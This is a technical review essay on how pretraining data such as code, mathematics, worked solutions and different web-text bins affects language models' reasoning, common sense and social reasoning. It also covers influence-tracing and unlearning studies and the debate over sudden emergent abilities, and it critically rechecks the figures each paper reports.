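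The percentages must be relative changes, because no model in the table scores above 19 per cent on Minerva-Math and so none could drop by 71 points. They seem to come from a larger model with 64 experts, whose scores appear only in charts. For the four models above, the average of the table's scores is 3 to 6 per cent lower with code than without it. The paper's own averages, which evidently include some tests missing from the table, fall by 6.0, 4.0, 3.1 and 20.0 per cent, in the order of the models above. None of these falls matches 14.38 per cent, and only the smallest model's is larger.

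Relative changes are also unstable when scores are low. On the AIME 2025 competition, the 32-expert model scored 2.92 with code and 1.67 without, a rise of 75 per cent from a difference of 1.25 points. Across the eight tests, this model's average mathematics score fell by 5.8 per cent with code, but averaging the percentage changes from each test would suggest a rise of 3.8 per cent.

The OlympiadBench results are a more serious problem for the claim that code does most harm to hard mathematics, because all four models with published scores did better on these olympiad problems with code. The paper nevertheless describes the pattern as the same across model sizes. Part of the disagreement may be noise. On identical data, the 16-expert model beat the larger 32-expert model on OlympiadBench by four points, which is more than any difference that code made.

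The table also contains errors. Several averages are identical for the 32-expert and 16-expert models, and one PIQA score is 20 per cent on a test where guessing gives 50. The MATH-500 result is still fairly convincing, because it is in the same direction in four models. The conference website's summary of *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* describes the influence of code on reasoning as "limited", and the scores support that wording better than they support a drop of 14 per cent.

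### What counts as code

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they removed or added different things.

| Study | What the study calls code | What the model without code trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Public Python files | Web text, news, encyclopedias and books |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Files in 25 programming languages, with markup such as Markdown and HTML in some mixtures | Web text, books and papers, with GitHub and Stack Exchange removed |
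| Zhao and colleagues | Files that are mostly executable code | All other domains, including mathematics and Code-NL |

Aryabumi and colleagues removed Stack Exchange from the text to keep code out of their baseline, so that model also lacked pages where people explain a problem and work through it with snippets. The corresponding model in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was trained on plenty of such pages. If explanations with code are what helps, adding code could improve the first model but not the second. Code and these pages would then be at least partly redundant, and both studies' measurements would be correct.

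Another experiment by Aryabumi and colleagues fits this account. When they replaced 15 per cent of a code-only model's training data with GitHub issues, Stack Exchange threads and notebooks, reasoning improved by 6.3 per cent and programming got 9.4 per cent worse. Replacing 20 per cent with markup improved reasoning by 2.8 per cent. But a model trained only on code would probably benefit from any ordinary language. The largest gain in reasoning, 9 per cent, came from replacing 10 per cent of the code with synthetic Python problems whose solutions had been formally verified. This supports Zhao and colleagues only if the problems came with explanations, which outsiders can't check because Cohere has not released the dataset.

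Zhao and colleagues did not test their explanation directly either, because they never removed Code-NL. If this mixed text causes the gains, removing it should lower reasoning scores whether or not the standalone code is present.

The studies also replaced code with different text. Aryabumi and colleagues reduced the share of code and added web text and books, whereas part of what replaced code in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was mathematics. If code made up 20 per cent of their mixture, removing it would have given the model 25 per cent more mathematics, which alone could explain higher scores on MATH-500. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Code may therefore not interfere with mathematical reasoning beyond reducing the amount of mathematics in the mixture. The DeepSeek experiment is better evidence of interference, because mixing in code lowered mathematics scores even though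 the amount of mathematics stayed the same.

Code can also raise mathematics scores when it replaces some of the mathematics in the training data. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter IBM Granite model about 27 billion tokens of mid-training. Its average score on MATH-500 and two years of AIME rose from 9.0 to 36.4 when mathematics was the only specialist subject, and to 45.0 when the same token budget included both mathematics and code. The gains were much smaller on GSM8K (1.5 points) and a leaderboard version of MATH (0.7 points). The added code included both programming problems with long written reasoning and ordinary GitHub files, so the result is compatible with either explanation.

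Supporters of code can still claim that it is better than general web text in some circumstances, particularly before training on mathematics or when the model can run programs. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that adding more standalone code to a corpus with plenty of mathematics and explained code improves a model's mathematics little or not at all. Neither side has shown that its result holds for the other's corpus.

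### Worked solutions within a fixed mathematics budget

Mathematical text, like code, comes in many kinds, and some help a model solve problems more than others. Shao and colleagues trained copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on different mathematical collections, using 150 billion tokens for each. The copy trained on arXiv papers solved 3.3 per cent of GSM8K, compared with 2.9 per cent before this training. The copy trained on mathematical web pages collected by DeepSeek solved 23.8 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained on code did not benefit from the papers either. Shao and colleagues caution that papers might still help in combination with other data or in larger models. Papers may be a poor source for learning elementary steps because they usually assume that readers can already do them.

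Zhao and colleagues looked for the most useful part of their mathematics domain by searching for documents that set out reasoning in visible steps, which they call cognitive scaffolds. One example is the problem of finding all integers n such that n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. The solution has numbered steps that simplify the problem, limit the possible values and check the result.

To find such documents, they trained a simple text classifier to distinguish 200,000 samples of code from 200,000 samples of ordinary web text. They then ran it on the mathematics domain and selected the documents that looked most like code. These replaced other mathematics documents, so the total amount of mathematics did not change.

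| Test | Relative change with more scaffolds |
|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | +47.8% |
| College Math | +30.1% |
| MATH | +23.2% |
| MathBench | +14.5% |
| CMath (Chinese primary school) | −2.0% |
| GSM8K | −6.3% |
| All mathematics tests | +17.6% |

Programming scores fell by about 1 per cent. The comparison is more informative than one that removes a whole domain, because both models trained on the same amount of mathematics. The gain on hard problems is large, and the loss on easy ones suggests that the scaffolds displaced simpler explanations that helped with school arithmetic.

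It is less clear that visible reasoning caused the gain. The selected documents averaged modestly more steps of derivation than the original data (4.4 against 3.4), but they were also more than five times as long, and more than half of their text was indented, compared with almost none of the original. The classifier's training included no examples of good or bad reasoning. It was 97 per cent accurate at distinguishing code from web text, but this does not measure how well it finds worked solutions. Selecting equally long documents without the code-like layout would be a useful control. Zhao and colleagues again report relative changes, and they give no table of scores for this experiment or results for other amounts of scaffolding.

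Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, studied how much of a fixed budget should go to worked reasoning. Giving worked reasoning 10 to 20 per cent of the budget lowered a 150-million-parameter model's loss on GSM8K. They examined the trade-off more closely by training a tiny model on an artificial world with 64 objects and 8 relations. The model saw every fact on its own, such as which object a relation leads to from a given starting point, but saw only some of the facts in chains of several steps. They then tested whether it could use the remaining facts in a chain. Training on a mixture of single facts and chains worked better than training on either alone.

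When chains were longer, it was generally better to use more of the training budget on single facts, because each chain took up more of the budget and the model still needed to know every fact it might have to combine. The same might apply to mathematics, where a corpus of long solutions could leave out many of the simple results that other problems depend on. That would fit the lower GSM8K scores with scaffolds, but the artificial task is too simple to establish that the same thing happens in mathematics.

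### Which properties of code matter

If a property of code other than its content helps reasoning, changing that property should reduce the benefit. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,331 fine-tuning runs on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. These fine-tuning results may not apply to pretraining.

The researchers collected 120,000 programming tasks and had GPT-4o-mini write solutions in ten programming languages. They also took 120,000 instructions without code from another dataset. They fine-tuned models on the code, on the language instructions or on an equal mix of both, and compared the results with the original models. Fine-tuning on code or the mix gave the best result on 86 per cent of tests of mathematics and code understanding, and on 64 per cent of language tests. The 64 per cent is weak evidence that code helps with language,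 because if the three kinds of fine-tuning were equally good and always beat the original, the two with code would come first 67 per cent of the time by chance.

They then altered the code in various ways and repeated the fine-tuning.

| Change | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the layout or syntax | Delete all spaces and line breaks | Usually the largest losses, especially in mathematics and code |
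| Change names or comments | Rename a variable "var_4" or swap comments between programs | Smaller losses |
| Rewrite as pseudocode or a flowchart | "FOR EACH character, IF not vowel" | Often as good as the original code or better, except for writing code |
| Rewrite as steps in plain language | "Check if the input is valid" | Generally the worst of the rewritten forms |
| Add misleading comments | A warning that the code may summon aliens | Often little loss |

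The models therefore did not need programs that run, and meaningful names mattered less than layout. Pseudocode and flowcharts keep the order of the steps and the conditions for each, usually in fewer tokens than the program. This supports Zhao and colleagues' idea that explicit structure matters more than executable code. The poor results for plain-language steps are harder to reconcile with that idea, because those steps also preserve the logic. Layout itself, or some other regularity of form, may also help.

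Waheed and colleagues group pseudocode and flowcharts with deleted spaces as structural changes, which makes the main finding less clear. Structural changes did more damage on average, but two of them often did none. "Structure" here covers both the layout of the text and the logic of the procedure, and a rewritten solution can keep one without the other. GPT-4o-mini wrote the pseudocode, flowcharts and plain-language steps, so they may differ in quality as well as form.

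The choice of programming language had a small effect. Java and Rust were often among the best for mathematics, and Python for language tasks. Waheed and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in lower-level languages helps with mathematics, but they did not test this explanation separately.

### Mathematics and other kinds of reasoning

The DeepSeek results suggest that mathematics helps beyond its own subject. Training on mathematics after general text raised the model's score on MMLU from 25.9 to 33.1 and on BIG-Bench Hard from 27.7 to 32.7. However, the model had scored close to chance on MMLU before this training, and it may have learned only the mathematics and science in the exams, or their multiple-choice format. The mathematics also added 150 billion tokens of training, and the same amount of good web text might have had a similar effect.

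Zhao and colleagues kept the budget fixed and found no such benefit. The table gives their results for the dense models, which seem free of the errors in the other figures.

| Model | Training data | HumanEval | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5B | Everything | 48.8 | 52.0 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| | Without code | 25.0 | 53.8 | 61.0 | 62.8 |
| | Without mathematics | 49.4 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
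| 1B | Everything | 24.4 | 33.9 | 28.5 | 47.4 |
| | Without code | 2.4 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 48.9 |
| | Without mathematics | 9.2 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 49.0 |

Models trained without mathematics did as well on MMLU as models trained on all the data, and slightly better on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Removing code improved scores on all three tests. The differences were small for the 5B model. Removing either mathematics or code raised the 1B model's score by six to eight points on ARC-Challenge but by less than two on HellaSwag, so the 1B model trained on all the data may have been unusually bad at exam questions.

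Zhao and colleagues also state that mathematics lowers scores by 17.3 per cent on CruxEval, a test of predicting what a program will output. But all four models with published scores did better on it with mathematics, by 1.0 to 4.8 points. Predicting a program's output requires following a series of steps exactly, so it would not be surprising if mathematics helped.

Their comprehensive reasoning category consists of HellaSwag and PIQA, which most researchers would call tests of common sense. They did not use a test like BIG-Bench Hard, so the results do not rule out a benefit for logical puzzles or planning. Runwal and colleagues did use BIG-Bench Hard, and found that mid-training with mathematics raised the Granite model's score by only 0.9 points, while adding code raised it another 1.3. Mathematics alone raised the GSM8K score by 15.6 points. HellaSwag fell from 83.5 to 78.7, and Winogrande,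 which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, fell from 80.4 to 75.3. Every mid-training run included mathematics, so the results do not show whether other text would have caused the same losses.

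## Where common sense and social reasoning come from

Adding code or mathematics to a corpus did little to improve scores on common-sense tests such as HellaSwag, and sometimes lowered them. The text that supports common sense is probably elsewhere in the corpus, but no domain is an obvious candidate. Dolma 3, for example, has domains for code and mathematics but none for everyday life.

Common sense also comes in several kinds, which may have different sources. Physical common sense, which PIQA tests, concerns objects and materials, such as knowing that a damp cloth picks up spilled flour better than a fork does. Social common sense, which SocialIQA tests, concerns people, such as knowing that someone who has forgotten a friend's birthday will probably want to apologise. General common sense, which HellaSwag tests, covers how everyday events involving people and objects usually unfold. Social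 reasoning is broader than social common sense because it includes working out what someone falsely believes or whether a remark was sarcastic.

### Why the source is a puzzle

People rarely write down what everyone knows. Gordon and Van Durme named this problem reporting bias in 2013, and showed that "murdered" appeared far more often than "breathed" in a large collection of text, although everyone breathes and very few people are murdered. A program that inferred facts about the world from word counts would get many ordinary facts wrong.

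A language model could learn common sense in two ways. Some documents, such as instructions, advice columns and answers to beginners' questions, spell out the obvious because their readers need help, and a model might learn most of its common sense from these. Or it might infer common sense from text that takes it for granted. A story in which a man apologises after forgetting a birthday doesn't state any rule about apologies, but a model that has learned the rule will predict the story better. A few kinds of document should matter much more than the rest if the first account is right, whereas the support should be spread over much of the corpus if the second is.

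Early studies established that models learn some common sense from text, but need a lot of text to do so. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues reported in 2021 that RoBERTa-style models learned most of the tested grammatical features from 10 to 100 million words, but needed far more for common-sense knowledge. Shwartz and Choi found in 2020 that language models partly overcome reporting bias. The models judged common but seldom mentioned events more plausible than raw counts would suggest, although they also overestimated very rare events. Neither study traced the knowledge to particular parts of a corpus.

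### Sorting a corpus into 576 bins

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, tried to trace social reasoning in Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model to parts of its pretraining data. After removing duplicates, they had about 1.26 billion documents from Dolma 3. They sorted the web pages and PDFs with WebOrganizer, a labelling system introduced in *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025). Wettig's team had a 405-billion-parameter Llama model label sample pages, then trained two 140-million-parameter classifiers to assign such labels with less compute. One assigns a topic, such as Social Life or Health, and the other assigns a format, such as Q&A Forum or News Article. The 24 topics and 24 formats combine into 576 bins, and each document falls into one of them.

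The largest bin has over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, so a proportional sample would have left many bins nearly empty. Matlin and colleagues therefore took 10,000 documents from each bin, or all of its documents if it had fewer. This gave 5,678,621 documents, totaling about 10.5 billion tokens.

Four benchmarks were chosen to separate the subject of a test from the kind of ability the test requires. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

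| Subject | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA | MMLU, social science subjects |
| STEM | ARC-Challenge | MMLU, STEM subjects |

For each benchmark, they used TrackStar to compare every document's gradient with the average gradient of the correct answers. They then averaged the scores within each bin and put the benchmarks on a common scale:

m_b(k) = (1/n_k) Σ s(d, b), summed over the n_k sampled documents d in bin k

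z_b(k) = (m_b(k) − mean of m_b) ÷ (standard deviation of m_b), both taken over all 576 bins

Here s(d, b) is the influence score of document d for benchmark b. A bin with z = 2 scores two standard deviations above the average bin. A negative z means the bin scores below average. Matlin and colleagues warn on their project page that it does not mean the text is harmful.

Scores for single documents are very noisy, which is why they are averaged. Averaging 10,000 scores with independent errors makes the error 100 times smaller. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the documents in a bin share. If TrackStar overrates short question-and-answer documents, for example, it will overrate a bin full of them however large the sample.

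The whole project took about 37,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors, including the unlearning runs.

### SocialIQA and three exams

Matlin and colleagues compared the four sets of 576 scores by correlation. SocialIQA was the outlier, with correlations of 0.06 with MMLU social sciences, 0.22 with ARC-Challenge and 0.09 with MMLU STEM. The other three had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Two figure captions in the paper put the lower end of that range at 0.53, which would still leave SocialIQA as the outlier. The lower figure fits better with the paper's finding that the average correlation among the other three is 0.52 higher than SocialIQA's average correlation with them, which would make it about 0.64.

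MMLU's social science questions therefore draw on much the same documents as its science questions, even though they are about people. ARC-Challenge also belongs with the MMLU tests, as it did when Olmo 3's developers grouped benchmarks by how they rank existing models. All three are exams, so the design, which was meant to contrast reasoning with knowledge, may mostly contrast exams with a test about everyday life.

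Documentation, which includes technical manuals and source code, was by far the strongest format for the exams, with average scores of 1.97 to 2.40 across topics. Customer Support was the strongest for SocialIQA (1.07), followed by Documentation (0.44) and FAQ (0.35). News articles scored below average for all four benchmarks.

The ten highest bins for SocialIQA are a mixture.

| Rank | Topic | Format | Average words | Rank for MMLU social sciences |
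|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Literature | Customer Support | 245 | Outside the top 20 |
| 2 | Industrial | Documentation | 5,738 | 1 |
| 3 | Health | Documentation | 7,473 | 2 |
| 4 | Industrial | Structured Data | 2,074 | 17 |
| 5 | Industrial | Legal Notices | 5,748 | 4 |
| 6 | Fashion & Beauty | Documentation | 4,516 | 15 |
| 7 | Home & Hobbies | Documentation | 5,151 | 14 |
| 8 | Science & Technology | Documentation | 4,953 | 9 |
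| 9 | Social Life | Q&A Forum | 1,148 | Outside the top 20 |
| 10 | Social Life | About (Personal) | 508 | Outside the top 20 |

Matlin and colleagues describe the support for SocialIQA as "diffuse and narrative/interpersonal". "Diffuse" is fair, since the positive scores are spread over more topics and formats than for the exams. This spread favours the idea that models pick up social common sense from many kinds of text whose writers take it for granted. "Narrative/interpersonal" describes only half of the top 20 bins. The other half are manuals, tables and legal notices. The bins ranked 2 to 8 are all also in the top 20 for MMLU social sciences.

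Industrial manuals probably don't teach a model about hurt feelings, but they may help with something all the benchmarks share, such as multiple-choice questions or formal English. The settings listed in the paper also suggest that TrackStar processed only the first 1,024 tokens of each document, so only the opening pages of a 5,000-word manual would count.

### Literature and customer support

The top bin in the table combines WebOrganizer's Literature topic with its Customer Support format. It has scores of 16.00 for SocialIQA, −7.31 for MMLU social sciences, −1.92 for ARC-Challenge and −5.75 for MMLU STEM. The Literature topic includes criticism, linguistics and philosophy. Although WebOrganizer defines Customer Support as troubleshooting guides for the public, Matlin and colleagues describe the bin's contents as short, dialogue-rich questions and answers of the kind found in book clubs.

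This one bin accounts for 44 per cent of all the variation in SocialIQA's profile. Its standardised score is 16, which squares to 256, and the squares of all 576 scores add up to 576. Without this bin, SocialIQA would still be the outlier, but its correlations with the other benchmarks would rise from 0.06–0.22 to 0.35–0.37. The correlations among the exams would hardly change.

Another finding depends even more on Literature's Customer Support bin. Matlin and colleagues report that social and STEM tests differ more in reasoning than in knowledge. Their evidence is the largest gap between two benchmarks on any topic, which is 0.91 for the reasoning pair (Literature, in favour of SocialIQA) and 0.63 for the knowledge pair (Software Development, in favour of MMLU STEM). Each topic's score is an average over 24 formats. Without the Customer Support bin, and with all other scores unchanged, Literature's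 gap would shrink to about 0.17. The reasoning pair's largest gap would then be 0.67, for Travel, which is close to the knowledge pair's 0.63.

The bin could owe its score to content or to style. A discussion question about why a character lied to her sister is very like a SocialIQA question, so a model might learn about motives from such pages. But they are also short, address the reader as "you" and answer questions, and SocialIQA's questions are short too. Three other results point towards style:

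- The same bin ranks first for a set of questions about justice on which the model scored 42.6 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Documents can't be supporting an ability that the model lacks.
- On six other tests, mostly of social reasoning, the bin's average score is 4.7, while the bin for History & Geography in the same format averages −9.3. There is no obvious reason why help pages about history should work against social reasoning when those about books support it.
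- On ARC-Challenge, the bin scored −0.8 for questions the model answered correctly and −6.8 for those it got wrong. The paper treats the difference as a link between this text and correct reasoning, but both scores are negative.

Matlin and colleagues warn in their later position paper that a readable label is only a hypothesis, because a text's structure, source or vocabulary could produce the same score.

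Even if the content is what matters, the bin is too small to be where the model learned most of its social common sense. It contains about 34,000 documents and 10 million tokens, out of roughly 2.1 trillion tokens in the sorted part of the corpus. The scores measure the average influence of a document, not the total contribution of a bin, so a bin with a modest average and billions of tokens could matter much more. The largest bin of fiction by far is Literature in the Creative Writing format, with 46.6 billion tokens. But Creative Writing as a whole scored near zero for SocialIQA, so the map offers little support for the popular idea that models learn about people mainly from novels.

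### Forgetting the influential documents

Matlin and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on the documents that TrackStar picked out. For each topic and benchmark, they trained one copy of the base model to unlearn the 200 documents with the highest influence scores. Another copy unlearned 1,000 random documents from the same topic, according to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the study's interactive companion, though the first version of the paper describes the two groups as equal in size. The unlearning method gives equal weight to removing the chosen text and preserving other text. Three runs of each kind on 24 topics gave 72 pairs to compare for each benchmark.

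| Benchmark | Accuracy before unlearning | Median extra loss from influential documents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 points | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only the SocialIQA result is clear. The effect on MMLU STEM was significant in one test but not in another, and the effect on MMLU social sciences was not reliable. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage than forgetting influential ones.

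The SocialIQA effect is unlikely to be chance, and unlearning the influential group can't have done more damage simply because the group contained more documents. The effect is small, though, at about one in fifty of the questions the model could answer. Documents in a group of 200 may also come up more often during unlearning than documents in a group of 1,000, which could make the model forget them more thoroughly. The influence scores and the damage measurements came from the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether other social abilities suffered.

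The null results for the exams could mean that many documents teach the same facts, so that forgetting 200 of them makes no difference. They could also mean that the influence scores are poor. If the scores are unreliable for three of the four benchmarks, there is less reason to trust the details of the fourth profile.

#### Whether the topics matter

The table compares documents on the same topic, so it supports the ranking of documents but doesn't test the map of topics. In a separate experiment, the model was made to forget 2,000 documents from one topic at a time. Forgetting Education & Jobs documents lowered scores the most on average, including by 2.7 points on SocialIQA. But forgetting random documents from the whole corpus lowered scores about as much as forgetting most single topics, so there is little sign that any particular topic was special.

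Matlin and colleagues also asked whether the topic labels help damage one ability without damaging the others. They divided the loss on SocialIQA by the average change on the other three benchmarks.

| Documents forgotten | Loss on SocialIQA relative to the other benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Most influential, from the whole corpus | 14.4 |
| Random, from Literature | 11.6 |
| Most influential, from Literature | 8.6 |

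All three kinds of forgetting harmed SocialIQA the most, but choosing influential documents within Literature was the least selective. In another version of the test, the researchers tried three topics for SocialIQA and kept the best one. Restricting the documents to that topic made the damage about twice as selective as using the whole corpus. The map's value therefore depends on how the test is set up, and a developer would need trial runs to find out which topic to use.

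Ai2 (2026), the institute that built Olmo 3, points out in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* that the study's results do not amount to a recipe such as adding more literature.

### Other tests of social reasoning

The main results use only one benchmark for social reasoning, SocialIQA, so its unusual profile could be specific to that benchmark rather than typical of social reasoning. Matlin and colleagues also scored the corpus for about a dozen other tests, which cover sarcasm, negotiation, moral judgement, social bias and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want).

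Most of these tests look more like the exams than like SocialIQA. The bins that most consistently supported the 12 tests were manuals, legal notices, tables and academic papers. Politics in the Documentation format scored positively on all 12, with an average of 3.47, but its average on the science tests that served as controls was slightly higher, at 3.57. For the six strongest of the additional tests, the top bins contained fewer social words than the average bin in the corpus. The conversational half of SocialIQA's profile is therefore not typical of social tests. It may reflect the narrower skill of guessing how people react in everyday situations, or just the wording of the questions.

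The largest effect in the study comes from one of these additional tests, ToMBench, which includes questions about hints, social blunders and stories in which people don't mean what they say. After the model had forgotten documents on Social Life, its accuracy on these questions fell by 24.4 points more than after a control run, with a 95 per cent interval of 10.8 to 38.0. On the researchers' preferred measure, the drop was 12.3 points. Forgetting documents on science and technology had almost no effect. Forgetting Social Life didn't affect accuracy on simple questions about false beliefs, such as where someone will look for an object that another person has moved.

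This is fairly direct evidence that text about family, friends and relationships helps a model understand what people mean. However, it rests on only three kinds of question and three runs of each, and the model was near its maximum score on several parts of ToMBench, where differences are hard to measure. The influence scores did not predict the result, since Social Life had only a middling score for these questions and influence did not correlate with damage across the 24 topics. A developer who relied on the influence map would have overlooked the topic that mattered most, at least for this ability.

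### Two other corpora

The paper's August 2026 revision repeats the study with two other 7-billion-parameter models whose training data is public, Comma and DCLM-Baseline. Comma was trained on the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and the study uses the version trained for 2 trillion tokens. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues assembled the collection from 30 sources, including research papers, code, books, encyclopedias and transcripts of speech (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025). DCLM-Baseline was trained mainly on filtered web pages.

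Unlearning influential documents again caused selective damage in both models, but the helpful bins differed between corpora. The selective damage makes it less likely that the SocialIQA effect is peculiar to Olmo 3. Because the helpful bins differed, a list of them from Dolma 3 can't guide the choice of data from another corpus.

The change in the map has at least two possible explanations. A label such as "Literature, Customer Support" may cover very different pages in a collection of openly licensed text than in a general crawl of the web. Or models may be able to learn the same social knowledge from several kinds of text, and each model learned it from whatever its corpus contained. The second explanation fits the idea that common sense is implicit in most writing about people. Distinguishing the two would require putting the same documents into both corpora.

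Matlin and colleagues also applied WebOrganizer's labels, which are for web pages, only to the web pages and PDFs in Dolma 3. They left out the separate domains for code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia, which supply about 10 per cent of Olmo 3's training tokens. The study therefore can't show whether Wikipedia's biographies and plot summaries or GitHub code support social reasoning.

### Unlearning whole sources and reweighting topics

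Two other methods work with larger units. In the 2024 unlearning study that included the experiment on Wikipedia's mathematics pages, Zhao, Du and colleagues made Llama 2 forget 48 datasets one at a time and measured the effect on nine kinds of ability. Forgetting books affected an unusually wide range of abilities. This does not mean that fiction is the source of common sense, because books also contain arguments, explanations and facts, and a model that becomes worse at long, well-formed prose may do worse on many tests at once.

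Wettig and colleagues changed the pretraining mixture rather than the finished model. They trained many small models on different mixtures of topics and formats, used the results to predict good mixtures for MMLU and HellaSwag, and then trained larger models on those mixtures. Scores improved, and combining the best topics with the best formats improved them further. The mixture for MMLU had more science and technology text, while the one for HellaSwag had more pages about the home and hobbies.

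Reweighting is the most useful of the three methods for a developer, because it involves training models on the new mixtures. It is less informative about why a topic helps. Many of HellaSwag's questions come from WikiHow, a website of household and practical instructions. Extra pages about the home could teach a model how ordinary tasks proceed, or could just make it better at predicting WikiHow's style. The influence scores for literature and customer support have the same problem.

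| Study | What the researchers changed | Main result for common sense | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matlin and colleagues | Forgot small groups of influential documents | SocialIQA draws on different text from three exams | Scores may reflect style, and the map changes with the corpus |
| Zhao, Du and colleagues | Forgot whole datasets | Books affect many abilities | Forgetting may do general damage to language |
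| Wettig and colleagues | Trained on new mixtures of topics and formats | HellaSwag and MMLU favour different topics | HellaSwag's own text comes partly from how-to pages |

The studies by Wettig and by Matlin agree most clearly that the text that helps a model pass exams differs from the text that helps it with everyday situations. They reached this result with different benchmarks and methods, which makes it more credible than either study's detailed findings about which text supports which ability. The study by Zhao and Du agrees in a weaker sense, since it also found that different sources affect different abilities.

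The studies agree less about stories. Making Llama 2 forget books affected a wide range of abilities, but in Olmo 3, creative writing had an average influence near zero on SocialIQA. Both results could be right, since books may matter due to their quantity, or for abilities other than predicting how people react. Deciding between these explanations would require a removal experiment that replaced fiction with other text of similar length and quality, which none of the three studies included.

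Developers design many data filters and mixtures to raise MMLU scores, which favours science pages and manuals. A developer who chose a mixture by MMLU alone could weaken the model's common sense about everyday situations, and would need a test such as HellaSwag or SocialIQA to detect the loss.

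## Sudden gains, minimum data shares and the timing of data

Most of the experiments described so far compare models of one size at one point in training. Such comparisons can mislead if an ability appears suddenly, because a domain may look useless in a model slightly too small to benefit from it. They can also mislead if the benefit of some data appears only after a later stage of training.

### The dispute over sudden gains

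Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. For LaMDA, a Google model, the rise came at 68 billion. Nothing in the smaller models' scores suggested that a sharp rise was coming. If such jumps are real, experiments on small models may not reveal which data an ability needs.

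In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most of these jumps come from how answers are scored. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two measures that give no partial credit. One requires the whole answer to match the reference answer exactly, and the other requires the model to give the correct option the highest probability. A model's accuracy on single tokens may improve smoothly while these measures stay near their lowest values.

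Suppose, as an invented example, that the loss on each token of a correct answer halves whenever the model becomes ten times larger. The probability of each token is e^(−loss), and the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Accuracy per token | All 10 tokens correct | All 20 tokens correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |
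| 100 million | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 13.5% |
| 100 billion | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 37% |

On a test with 100 answers of 20 tokens each, the two smallest models would almost certainly score zero and the largest about 37, even though accuracy per token rises steadily across the models. If the answers were twice as long, a model would have to be one size larger to get the same score. This may partly explain why GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters for sums with four or five digits, though longer sums are also harder.

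Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden gains, they found that the loss on correct answers was already falling in models whose accuracy had not begun to rise. But they thought exact matching could explain only some of the jumps, because classification tasks with short answers also show sudden gains.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same loss scored almost the same on 12 benchmarks, regardless of size. On eight of the benchmarks, including HellaSwag, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese tests, all three models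 stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

To check whether the scoring method caused these jumps, Du and colleagues applied two continuous measures to MMLU and its Chinese equivalent. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, started to improve earlier, but it was no better than 0.75 until the threshold. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent also scores 0.75.

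This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump, but the models may still have learned something useful before the threshold. MMLU usually requires a model to name a letter, and the probability of the text of the correct answer might already have been rising.

The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to one corpus and one tokenizer. Du and colleagues note that loss values from different corpora are not directly comparable. They cite a study by Shin and colleagues in which training on a corpus that gave a lower loss did not always give better learning from examples in the prompt. Two data mixtures could therefore produce the same average loss but very different GSM8K scores.

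The dispute affects how researchers can trace an ability to data. If the sudden jump comes from the scoring, they can study the ability in small models by measuring the loss on correct answers. If the ability depends on a loss threshold, a model just past the threshold is a poor choice for removal experiments, because removing almost any large domain could raise the loss enough to return the score to chance. Many domains would then look essential.

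*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* describes randomness as a major confounder in studies of emergence. Near the model size at which an ability appears, training runs that differ only in their random seed can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. A researcher who trains one model with a domain and one without it could mistake luck for a large effect of the data.

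### The minimum share of a fact-dense domain

Changing the data mixture can also produce sudden gains. In 2025, Gu and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text mixed with synthetic biographies of invented people, which are dense in facts that a model has to memorize because it can't infer them. As model size increased, the models went suddenly from memorizing very few of the biographies to memorizing most of them. Similarly, when the share of biographies in the mixture was below a critical value, a model memorized almost none of them, even with extensive training, but it learned them rapidly once the share was above that value.

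Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity, and the lowest average loss comes from filling it with whatever reduces the loss most per unit of space. In a simplified version of the argument, it pays to store biographies only if:

r × b > (1 − r) × w(C)

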